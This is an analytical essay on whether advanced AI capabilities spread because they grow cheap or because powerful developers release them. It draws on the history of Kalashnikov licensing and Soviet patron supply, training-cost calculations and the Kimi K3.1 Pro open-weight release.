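# Whether advanced AI spreads because it is cheap or because powerful actors release it: lessons from small arms

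## What it means for a capability to spread

Diffusion is the process by which a technology passes from the few actors that first have it to many others. Writers on security usually call this proliferation when the technology is dangerous. Advanced artificial intelligence is diffusing quickly. A small number of companies build the frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Within months, companies, governments and individuals who could never have built such a model can get one nearly as good. There are two competing explanations. The first is that capabilities spread because they become cheap. As chips and methods improve, smaller and smaller organisations can afford what only the richest could before. The second is that capabilities spread because powerful actors release them, as when a company publishes a model or a state pays for one and passes it on.

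Both explanations are also available for the spread of the Kalashnikov assault rifle, a Soviet design of the 1940s that factories on several continents have since made, and the rifle has a much longer record to examine. In 2006 Venezuela acquired a licence from the Russian manufacturer Izhmash for the AK-103, a later rifle of the Kalashnikov family, and for its ammunition. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Multiplying the Sources* (2007), a study by a Geneva research group, the licence ran for ten years and allowed Venezuela to assemble at most 25,000 rifles a year from kits that Izhmash supplied. (The study also reports an overall ceiling of 900,000 rifles, which does not fit the other two figures.)

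Twenty years later the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a product of its own on far looser terms. In October 2026 it made a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, available through its online service and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the model itself by 4 November. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that the files were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, by 5 November. Anyone could then download a model that, by Moonshot's figures, came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents.

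Did Venezuela get its rifles, and did the downloaders get their model, because such things had become cheap or because Izhmash and Moonshot chose to supply them?

### Making, having and using

An actor may be able to make a thing, have a copy of it, or have the means to use it. Having one of these does not mean having the others.

Making a rifle requires a factory, drawings, machine tools and people who know the work. A licence can transfer any of these, from a set of blueprints to a complete plant ready to run. Few states develop the technology themselves. The Small Arms Survey counted 17 states whose small-arms technology was in production abroad in 2006, against 52 that had acquired such technology from others. It estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of the military rifles made each year came from producers who had learned from somebody else. Possession requires only a finished rifle, while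 use also requires ammunition. Cartridges are so simple that manufacturers rarely license their production, and large firms will supply the machinery without a licence. Venezuela's arrangement fell between making rifles and merely possessing them, because a plant that assembles Russian kits can produce usable rifles only while the kits keep coming.

An advanced AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. In training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch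 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, means passing a request through the weights to get an answer. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that the chips supply.

The ability to make a frontier model consists of compute, data, money and skilled staff. A copy is a set of files containing the weights. The means to use it are the chips to run those files, and a large model requires far more in this respect than a rifle does. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. 问舟 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese news site ITHome, calculated in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that they fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk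 Management Framework*, expect the danger of misuse from the largest downloadable models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes substantial compute and expertise.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Users send requests to the developer's service and receive answers, so they can use the capability without holding any of the three things, and the developer can charge them, watch for abuse and cut them off. Some services also let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from fully open-source models, for which the developer also publishes the training data and code needed to reproduce the work. Most well-known "open" models are open-weight only. Their publishers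 may also attach conditions, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro under its own licence.

Model weights differ from rifles in two ways. First, anyone with one copy can make a thousand more for the cost of storage, and someone who shares a copy still has the original. Second, anyone with a copy and enough chips can train the model further, so having a model provides part of the ability to make one. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training its earlier model, K3. Lambert lists K3 among the open-weight releases of July 2026, so another company could in principle have started from the same files.

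However, publishing weights is much like licensing a factory in that neither transfer can be reversed. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. The Small Arms Survey reached the same conclusion about production know-how, which a licensee keeps even if it later falls out with the licensor.

Weapons reach new owners by several channels, and three of them matter most for the comparison:

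- Licensed production is manufacture of a weapon by a second producer with the permission, and usually the help, of the technology's owner. (Unlicensed production is manufacture of another's design without a valid licence.)
- Surplus is stock that its owner no longer needs and sells, gives away or loses control of.
- Patron supply is the provision of arms or technology by a state to clients for political ends, often below cost.

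Licensed production and patron supply overlap. The Soviet Union granted production licences mainly to gain influence in the receiving countries, so those licences were also a form of patron supply. Armies can also re-equip with surplus weapons, so their acquisitions are not necessarily evidence of new production. To estimate how many weapons the world's factories make, the Small Arms Survey (2006) first had to estimate how much of what states acquire is new and how much is surplus.

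### A test for the two explanations

Most things that spread widely are cheap, and somebody supplied them, so both explanations loosely fit nearly every case. The explanations conflict only as claims about what would have happened if the capability had been expensive or if powerful actors had not released it.

To tell whether an actor got a capability because it was cheap or because a supplier released it, we can ask whether the actor would still have got it, and how much later, if one supplier had withheld it and costs had stayed the same. We can then ask the same question with the supplier's decision unchanged and the cost higher. If cost decides, one supplier's restraint changes little, because the actor soon gets the capability from another supplier or a copyist, or develops it itself. If release decides, that restraint changes who holds the capability and when.

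*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple version of the first explanation. It initially assumes that actors can use only the models they train themselves, so a newcomer with a fixed budget has to wait until training becomes cheaper. It then drops this assumption and considers three other ways to gain access: using a model through its developer's service, downloading weights that a developer has released, or stealing weights. All three require someone else to have paid for the training, and the first two also require that party's consent.

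Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates the test with rough numbers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured in days how far such models trail the closed frontier. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had not released K3.1 Pro's weights, people who wanted a downloadable model would have used Ergo, or something better if it was available. By this measure, Moonshot's decision gave them at most 84 days of frontier progress. That would matter less to a firm summarising contracts than to an attacker racing to exploit a software flaw before it is fixed. The estimate assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way without Moonshot's release, which may be wrong, since competitors may publish partly because Moonshot does.

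The answer is less clear for Venezuela. There were other possible licensors besides Izhmash. Heckler & Koch of Germany had licensed its G3 rifle to manufacturers in 15 countries, and neighbouring Brazil made a Belgian rifle under licence. But whether any of these firms or their governments would have agreed to arm Venezuela depended on politics, however cheap rifles were.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar reasoning under the name "marginal risk", the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Its warning that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one applies to the whole test. Ten suppliers might each truthfully claim that their own restraint would change nothing, although restraint by all ten would change a great deal. So a finding that one supplier's decision made no difference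 does not by itself show that the capability spread because it was cheap, since there may simply have been other willing suppliers.

### Cheap to invent, to copy or to use

"Cheap" also needs defining, because a capability may be cheap to invent, to copy or to use, and small arms differ in these costs. Ammunition costs so little to develop that a licence could easily cost more than it saves. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are enormously expensive to develop, and so hard to reverse-engineer that the only unlicensed production the Small Arms Survey found was of Soviet designs. Rifles fall in between. A competent manufacturer can design one without ruinous expense because the technology is mature, but buying a licence is often the least costly way to start an industry.

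A frontier model is very expensive to develop, almost free to copy for anyone who has the weights, and expensive to run. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also produce a partial imitation at low cost without access to the weights. Saying that AI is getting cheaper is therefore incomplete without saying which cost is falling. Cheaper training lets more people make a model of a given quality, and cheaper running lets more people use one, but neither gives anyone a copy of a closed model.

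The two explanations are hard to separate mainly because a supplier's decision can itself make something cheap. A licence spares the licensee the research. Published weights, as Pilz and colleagues note, let others avoid the original investment, so they can download a model that one company spent a fortune to develop. TechNode reports that when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced software support for running the model on Huawei's AI systems. This spared the owners of those systems some of the work. A patron who sells rifles below cost lowers the price more directly. An observer who sees only the final low price will attribute the spread to cost, even though a supplier's decision lowered the price. Falling costs can also encourage a release, since a company gives up less by publishing a model once its rivals can build an equal one. The test has to establish whether the price would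 have fallen without the decision, and by when.

### Where the explanations part

The two explanations lead to different expectations on six questions:

- How far does permission matter to copying? If unlicensed makers produce as much as licensed ones, and as well, the owner's consent counts for little.
- What does surplus do? Old stock is cheap for the person who receives it, but it exists only because somebody once paid full price and somebody later let it go.
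- What do states add? The test is whether their clients would have bought the same arms, or obtained equivalent models, without a patron.
- How long do others take to catch up with the leader? A lag that stays short whichever supplier drops out points to cost. One that depends on the willingness of two or three companies to publish points to release.
- Who can run a copy? If few actors have the chips, a published model spreads its capability much less widely than its files.
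- Does withholding work? Here the evidence is most direct, because in some cases a supplier did refuse, and one can look at what the refused party did next and how long it took.

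## The case that falling cost spreads capabilities

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by AI and robotics researchers, opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and "autonomous weapons will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter argued that because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. It would then be only a matter of time, it said, before terrorists, dictators and warlords got them on the black market.

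Heather Roff, then of the University of Denver, had contributed to the letter, and she went further when defending it in Business Insider's *Here's the real reason researchers issued a dire warning about weapons*. "You can build rather crude systems rather easily and those can proliferate," she said. Unlike the letter's argument, hers doesn't require a major power to start the race or states to manufacture the weapons, since anyone could build a crude version and smuggle it.

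Simpson, a philosopher and former Royal Marine, replied from Oxford on the day the letter was released. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he argued that geopolitics largely explains why the Kalashnikov, and not the American M16, was used for so much of the killing in small wars. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured with Kalashnikovs, and after its collapse the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. Yet Simpson agreed with the letter about simple weapons. He thought a ban on sophisticated autonomous weapons might hold, because few actors can make them and their factories and tests are visible, but a ban on anything people can build in a basement would not.

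Those who expect falling cost to spread AI argue that today's frontier models will come within reach of small organisations, and then of individuals. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, write that capabilities tend to diffuse "even if leaders in AI choose not to share their models". They expect many poorer groups to be able to reproduce a new capability soon after a leader develops it. The research group Epoch AI was more optimistic about this prospect in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, writing that if trends hold, "any AI capability that exists today will soon be available for very cheap".

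### What it costs to use a model

The most striking evidence is the fall in the price of getting answers from existing models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported Epoch AI's work on five benchmarks, or standard tests for models, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over three years and found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

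How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how long ago the score was first reached. The price fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. When a score is first reached, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology drive the price down.

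These are all prices for using models, not for training them. Cheap use may even slow the spread of copies. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because the newest frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Someone who can rent a capability for almost nothing has less reason to download a model that has it, and so still depends on the developer's permission.

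Other measures show slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers for model quality and found that the adjusted price roughly halved each year, far less than a 13-fold drop. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether because of reasoning models, which generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and the number of tokens these models used rose faster than the price of a token fell. Zhu and Epoch can both be right, because a fixed level of performance gets cheaper very quickly while customers keep moving to models that do more work per task.

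Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable cheap models are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their scores suggest, though it still regards a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in cost as very fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites published estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

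In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidise their users. If so, the companies chose some of the fall and can reverse it.

### What it costs to train one

For an actor who wants to make a model without anyone's consent, the cost that matters is training. Epoch AI estimates that this cost is rising 3.5-fold a year at the frontier, but the cost of repeating what somebody has already done is falling. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match that model for a tenth of the price.

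Two kinds of progress lower the cost of AI. Chips deliver more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. Developers also find methods that need less computation to reach the same result, and these have lowered the cost more than improvements in chips have.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or roughly 6-fold a year, not counting cheaper chips. Over the same period, the training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and scale accounted for 80 to 90 per cent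 of performance at the frontier. The data therefore support the cost explanation well for performance levels already behind the frontier, but much less well for the frontier itself.

The best-known figure for cheap training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024), which put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. V3 has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training run. The cost covers that run, a further stage that lets the model handle longer texts, and the post-training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. DeepSeek based the total on about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company said it had left out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

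The $5.6 million is therefore what the successful run would have cost someone who rented the chips and already knew exactly what to do. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that only three to five other AI laboratories had done well at many of the tricks DeepSeek used to save computation. It also says the cost of repeating the work should fall. A newcomer with $5.6 million in 2024 would also have needed the expertise, and probably much more money for failed attempts. DeepSeek published the weights, so nobody had to repeat the work to use the model.

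### Waiting for the price to fall

How quickly does cheaper training bring a capability to poorer actors? The simple model that Pilz and colleagues built, in which actors can use only what they train themselves, gives a way to work this out. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. The price performance of hardware, *f_h*, converts the money into a number of computing operations, *b*. The efficiency of the algorithms, *f_a*, converts the operations into performance, *p*, such as a score on a test:

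b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which shifts the whole curve of performance against investment. Reaching a given level of performance then takes less investment, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys higher performance, which benefits the richest developer as well as the poorest. They call this the performance effect.

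In one illustration, three actors have constant budgets: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. Some useful or dangerous ability, "Capability X", appears once a model's performance passes a threshold. At first, none of them can reach that threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company and eventually the individual.

The length of the wait follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a level of performance costs C to train today and that its cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C divided by g to the power t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once that amount has fallen to B, which gives

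t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Suppose a model initially costs $100 million (C), the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost in 2023, and that cost falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3). An actor with $30 million then waits about 1.1 years to afford it, and an actor with $1 million waits about 4.2 years. Having one-thirtieth of the money adds only about three years to the wait.

The rate of decline matters more. Three-fold is a cautious estimate. The fall that Mertens and colleagues found suggests six-fold or more for low levels of performance. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for 60-fold, though a commenter there thought that was too high. The table gives the wait in years for a level of performance that costs $100 million today.

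| Yearly fall in cost | Budget of $30 million | Budget of $1 million | Budget of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

These are illustrations, and they leave out data, skilled staff and failed attempts. They also describe access to a fixed level of capability, so they don't capture the performance effect. When the $1 million actor reaches the old frontier after 4.2 years, a rival who has kept spending $100 million a year has benefited from the same improvements in chips and algorithms, and still trains with 100 times as much compute.

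The leaders' budgets have in fact grown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year while the cost of any given level falls 3-fold, an actor with a fixed budget waits longer for each generation. Next year's frontier starts out 3.5 times as expensive, so the wait for the $1 million actor is about 1.1 years longer than the original 4.2. By the time this actor reaches the first $100 million level, the leader has about 19,000 times as much training compute as the actor, up from 100 times at the start.

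So the access effect spreads older capabilities, while the newest stay with whoever spends most. How reassuring this is depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues hope that these leaders can use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one.

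### Whether the leaders' advantage lasts

Pilz and colleagues allow for one case in which the leaders lose their advantage, when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a useful improvement. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. Their "meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget.

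The argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. More training compute lowers the loss, but with steeply diminishing returns. Gundlach and colleagues use the formula

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is now the compute used in training, counted in operations. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Halving the rest takes about 90 times as much compute.

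The paper then compares two developers who each start with $1,000. The first spends $1,000 on every new model, while the second increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the first developer's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.9-fold a year even though its spending stays flat. The second developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

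At first the richer developer pulls ahead. With these values, its advantage in loss peaks at roughly 0.20 after about 3.3 years, then shrinks to about 0.09 by year ten, when it is spending about $340 million, some 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. The gap narrows because both models are approaching the same minimum loss, and the richer developer got near it sooner. With an older estimate of how compute affects loss, the peak comes after about ten years instead, so the timing is much less certain than the shape of the curve.

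The result assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data with the same objective of predicting text, that both get every improvement in hardware and algorithms, and that small differences in loss mean small differences in what the models can do. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that these assumptions always hold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can teach skills that are not in human text, and a slight advantage may decide who wins a contest.

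Their evidence is also mixed. By 2025, commercial models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best on one test, so the gap was closing for users paying a fixed price. For training, they had no cost data and used the number of weights as a rough stand-in. By that measure the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrowed the claim. It proved that the gap always closes in the long run if the measure of performance has an upper limit, as a percentage score does. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). In the paper's example, one software engineer checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants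 each piece to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between cheap and expensive models. Another engineer wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no obvious maximum, so this engineer keeps gaining from the most expensive model available.

Fogelson and colleagues think that some dangerous capabilities depend on crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, it is dangerous even if an expensive one can do it better. The case that falling cost spreads capabilities is most convincing for these, and Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute would delay a rival without stopping it. Other dangerous capabilities have no ceiling or depend on being ahead of an opponent,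 such as the number of targets an attacker can handle or the speed of exploiting a flaw. The richest actors could keep their advantage in those.

The assumption about shared progress is more questionable than the choice of measure because it depends on what suppliers do. Mertens and colleagues found that private techniques contributed as much as shared ones to making small models efficient, and that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small, obscure ones did. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The g in the waiting-time formula is therefore partly under the leaders' control. If they stop publishing their methods, costs fall more slowly for outsiders, who have to rediscover the methods or hire people who know them. Fogelson and colleagues reply that cheap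 models still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress does not stop entirely. Even then, secrecy can make catching up take longer.

### Equal cost, unequal spread

The formula includes only a cost, a budget and the rate at which the cost falls, not who the actor is or who its allies are. If cost alone explained the spread of capabilities, two groups with the same budget would get the same capability at about the same time, and two equally cheap products of similar quality would spread about equally.

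Simpson's account of the M16 and the Kalashnikov is evidence against this prediction, though not decisive. He does not compare their prices, and a defender of the cost explanation could say that the Kalashnikov was cheaper to make or easier to keep working. But production cost cannot explain which insurgents received Soviet-made Kalashnikovs, because a rifle cost the same to make whoever received it. According to Simpson, Moscow's preferences decided who did.

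The same difficulty is clearer with AI models. Two models of the same size and design cost about the same to copy and run. But if only one developer publishes its model's weights, that model can be on thousands of machines within days while the other stays on its owner's, a difference that the cost of copying cannot explain.

Cheaper training also cannot account for how soon downloadable models appear. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. If cost falls 3-fold a year, a developer who trains independently and arrives 93 days late needs about three quarters of the leader's budget, and even if it falls 60-fold, the developer needs about a third. Few organisations have that much money, and someone had to spend heavily and then decide to give the model away.

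A defender of the cost explanation can still argue that suppliers only change who gets a capability first, because falling costs eventually let everyone have it. That may be true, but the waits are long enough to matter. If training costs fall by a factor of three each year, an actor with $100,000 would have to wait more than six years to afford to train today's $100 million model, but could download it now if its developer had published the weights.

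## The case that powerful suppliers decide who gets a capability

C. J. Chivers, a war correspondent and former US Marine officer, makes a detailed case for the second explanation in *The Gun* (2010), his history of the Kalashnikov. In an adaptation of the book for HistoryNet, he argues that the rifle became the most common in the world because the Soviet Union used it to win allies and to arm anyone willing to harass the West. He thinks the rifle was good, but that its quality doesn't explain why there are so many.

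### How the Soviet Union spread its rifle

The Kalashnikov began as a state project. In 1938 the German army ordered a new cartridge, roughly midway in size and power between pistol and ordinary rifle cartridges, and Hugo Schmeisser later designed an automatic rifle to fire it. One soldier could carry the rifle and a few hundred of the lighter rounds. Soviet troops picked up some of these rifles as the Germans retreated. By March 1944 Soviet factories were producing a similar cartridge, and the Soviet Union needed a weapon to fire it.

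The first designer assigned to the job produced a rifle that was too heavy and then fell ill. In late 1945 the army opened a secret contest among the country's designers. Mikhail Kalashnikov, a sergeant with little education whose weapons had never been accepted, entered with a team of officers, engineers and draughtsmen. Their first entry did poorly, and for the last tests in 1947 they submitted practically a new rifle. Kalashnikov said the redesign was his idea, but his assistant, Aleksandr Zaitsev, said Kalashnikov had opposed it. The new rifle combined two moving parts into one heavy piece with enough momentum to push through dirt and soot, so it rarely jammed. The army put it into service in 1949. Chivers, in *How did the AK-47 become the most abundant weapon on earth?*, a second extract from the book, calls the Soviet state the real inventor.

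When Stalin died in 1953, a single plant in the Urals was making the Kalashnikov. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, began using arms as what Chivers calls "political currency". In 1955 the Soviet Union and seven Eastern European states formed the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance with a unified command. That autumn a secret memorandum made the pact's commanders responsible for supplying equipment of accepted types, which in practice meant Soviet ones. Common weapons simplified training and production, and would let allied armies share ammunition in a war. Subsidised plants in Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania made Kalashnikovs and cartridges, first for their countries' forces and then for export as well. Chivers writes that central decisions and national goals governed this output, and that normal market forces played no part.

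Outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union usually supplied finished rifles before it granted the right to make them. The first foreign plant was in China. In August 1951 the Soviet army agreed to give China the specifications for eight types of weapon, including mortars, machine guns and an older rifle, and by 1952 it had added artillery and tanks. It did not share the AK-47, which had only recently gone into production. By the mid-1950s China wanted newer guns, and in 1956 Factory 626 in Beian began making the Type 56, a Chinese Kalashnikov, so the world's two largest armies now had assembly lines for the same rifle. Moscow shared the technology with North Korea by 1958 and later helped to equip a plant in Egypt.

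China's experience gives some support to the supplier explanation. In the early 1950s it already had an arms industry and Soviet help with much larger weapons, but it made no Kalashnikovs until Moscow handed over the design. Cheaper manufacture cannot explain the timing, because the cheaper stamped version, the AKM, went into production in 1959, three years after the Chinese line opened. Bartocci writes in *Small Arms Review* that the early AK-47's receiver (the housing for its moving parts) had to be cut from solid steel because factories could not yet reliably stamp one from sheet metal. Forgotten Weapons' *AK and StG* also says that stamping required more expertise than the Soviets had at first.

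The Soviet Union usually charged friendly countries no royalties for making the rifle, but it did require a licence. According to the Small Arms Survey, Moscow granted licences only to its closest allies, which first had to buy a large number of the same weapon. Every agreement limited production to domestic needs and made exports subject to Soviet permission. The Register (2007), which calls the rifle an early example of "open-sourcing", is therefore wrong to say that friendly countries received the full specifications without a licence. Chivers adds that countries with Soviet weapons had to accept that they would depend on the Kremlin for resupply in a war.

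Chivers concludes from this history that the practical merits of the rifle "do not explain its proliferation". A good design may explain why soldiers liked the weapon, but not why factories made tens of millions, far more than anyone outside the socialist police states would have needed or wanted, or why governments then gave so many away or lost control of them. Chivers writes that few people would probably have heard of the AK-47 if it had been created in Luxembourg.

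### Rifles that spread by other routes

Luxembourg never tried to produce a rifle, but neighbouring Belgium produced a successful one in the same period, FN Herstal's FAL. The FAL and the German G3 spread mostly through sales and licences to states. The United States, the richest patron, backed the M16. The table gives estimates from the Small Arms Survey's *Small Arms, Big Business* (2001).

| Rifle | Country of origin | Number made | Countries using it | Other countries listed as producers |
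|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov family | Soviet Union | 70–100 million | more than 80 | at least 19 |
| FAL | Belgium | 5–7 million | 94 | 15 |
| G3 | West Germany | more than 7 million | more than 64 | 18 |
| M16 family | United States | more than 7 million | 67 | 4 |

The FAL spread to at least as many countries as the Kalashnikov. A rifle from a small state could therefore reach half the world's governments without a superpower giving it away, which is a problem for the Luxembourg argument. But Chivers is right if spread is measured by the number of rifles. There were at least ten times as many Kalashnikovs as FALs, with about a million Kalashnikovs for each country that used them, compared with some 50,000 to 75,000 FALs. The huge Soviet and Chinese armies account for part of this difference, but their size was also a matter of state policy.

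The FAL also owed some of its spread to a powerful state. Max Hastings, reviewing *The Gun* in The New York Review of Books, writes that Britain had developed a smaller round and wanted an assault rifle to rival the AK-47, but the United States insisted that its NATO allies standardise on a full-power 7.62 mm cartridge. For decades afterwards, European armies carried variations of the FAL, which its Belgian maker, FN, had adapted to the American round. The United States thus shaped the market for the FAL, although its own army chose a different rifle.

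The M16 shows that a supplier's power isn't enough to spread a rifle widely. It went to fewer countries than the FAL, and the table lists only four foreign producers. But it is a poor test of what generous American supply could have achieved. The first large order came only in December 1963, when Kalashnikov plants were already running across the socialist world, and the early M16 jammed so often in Vietnam that it caused a scandal.

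When the United States armed fighters abroad, it often gave them Kalashnikovs. In the 1980s it sent Chinese and Egyptian ones to the Afghan rebels, and after 2001 it handed out tens of thousands more in Afghanistan and Iraq. It may have chosen them in the 1980s to hide American involvement, but that probably doesn't explain why it chose them again after 2001.

Another American rifle, the AR-18, is a test of whether a weapon that is cheap to make will spread without a patron. The design firm ArmaLite began developing it in 1963 and used stamped steel. Bartocci explains that this made it cheaper than the M16 and possible for less developed countries to manufacture. ArmaLite licensed it to firms in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, but no country adopted it as its standard rifle. American Rifleman's *A Look Back at the ArmaLite AR-18/180* puts total production of the AR-180, the semi-automatic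 version for civilians, at 21,478. The AR-18 did not work as well as its rivals, which weakens it as evidence for Chivers. In one US Army test at extreme temperatures, it malfunctioned 112 times, against 11 for the M16. Its failure shows that low production cost did not guarantee success, but not that a reliable cheap rifle would also have failed.

### Why the early lead lasted

The Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) suggests that path dependence, an idea from economic history, explains why people still chose Kalashnikovs decades after the Soviet gifts of the 1950s and 1960s. A product with a small early advantage can build a larger one over time, until switching to a rival is costly. The product can then persist even if the rival is equally good or better.

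The rifle arguably had two early advantages. As a Soviet innovation, its design was not subject to copyright, and the Soviet Union distributed large stocks of it to sympathetic governments and rebels. An army that had the rifles also had trained soldiers, spare parts, repairers and perhaps a factory, which it would have had to retrain or replace to switch to another weapon. A rebel group also had reason to prefer the weapons its neighbours already used, because it could capture or buy more of them.

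Ammunition probably did less to lock users into Kalashnikovs than one might expect. According to the survey, the AK-47 and AKM fire one cartridge, the later AK-74 fires another, and newer models come in several calibres. Armies that moved from one Kalashnikov to the next therefore sometimes had to change cartridges, as they might have with a different family of rifles, but they stayed with Kalashnikovs anyway.

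Because of path dependence, a supplier's decision to release or withhold a design matters more early on. If Moscow had kept the design to itself in 1956, China and Eastern Europe would have had to copy it or choose something else, and another rifle might have gained the lead. A similar decision in the 1980s would have achieved much less. The Register points out that the "AK47s" of the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army were usually Chinese-made. By sharing the design, Moscow had created another supplier that could arm people without Moscow's approval.

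Those who held the rifle's design and the factories made the decisions that mattered, and other powers had little say even early on. In *From Russia With Blood*, Homans asked Chivers whether the United States could have limited the rifle's spread. Chivers replied that during the Cold War it could have done nothing to stop the mass production or stockpiling.

### Whether the rifle's quality was enough

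Other accounts credit the weapon itself more. MIT Technology Review argues that the rifle's success "was not a fluke", because relatively inexperienced workers could assemble it with loose tolerances, and people elsewhere could easily repair and manufacture it. In an admiring review of *The Gun* for Gulf News, the military historian Max Boot draws on Chivers's description of the loose-fitting parts and says the rifle beat its rivals because of how it performed in the field. Both accounts imply that the Soviet Union could not have spread a fragile or complicated rifle so far, however many it gave away.

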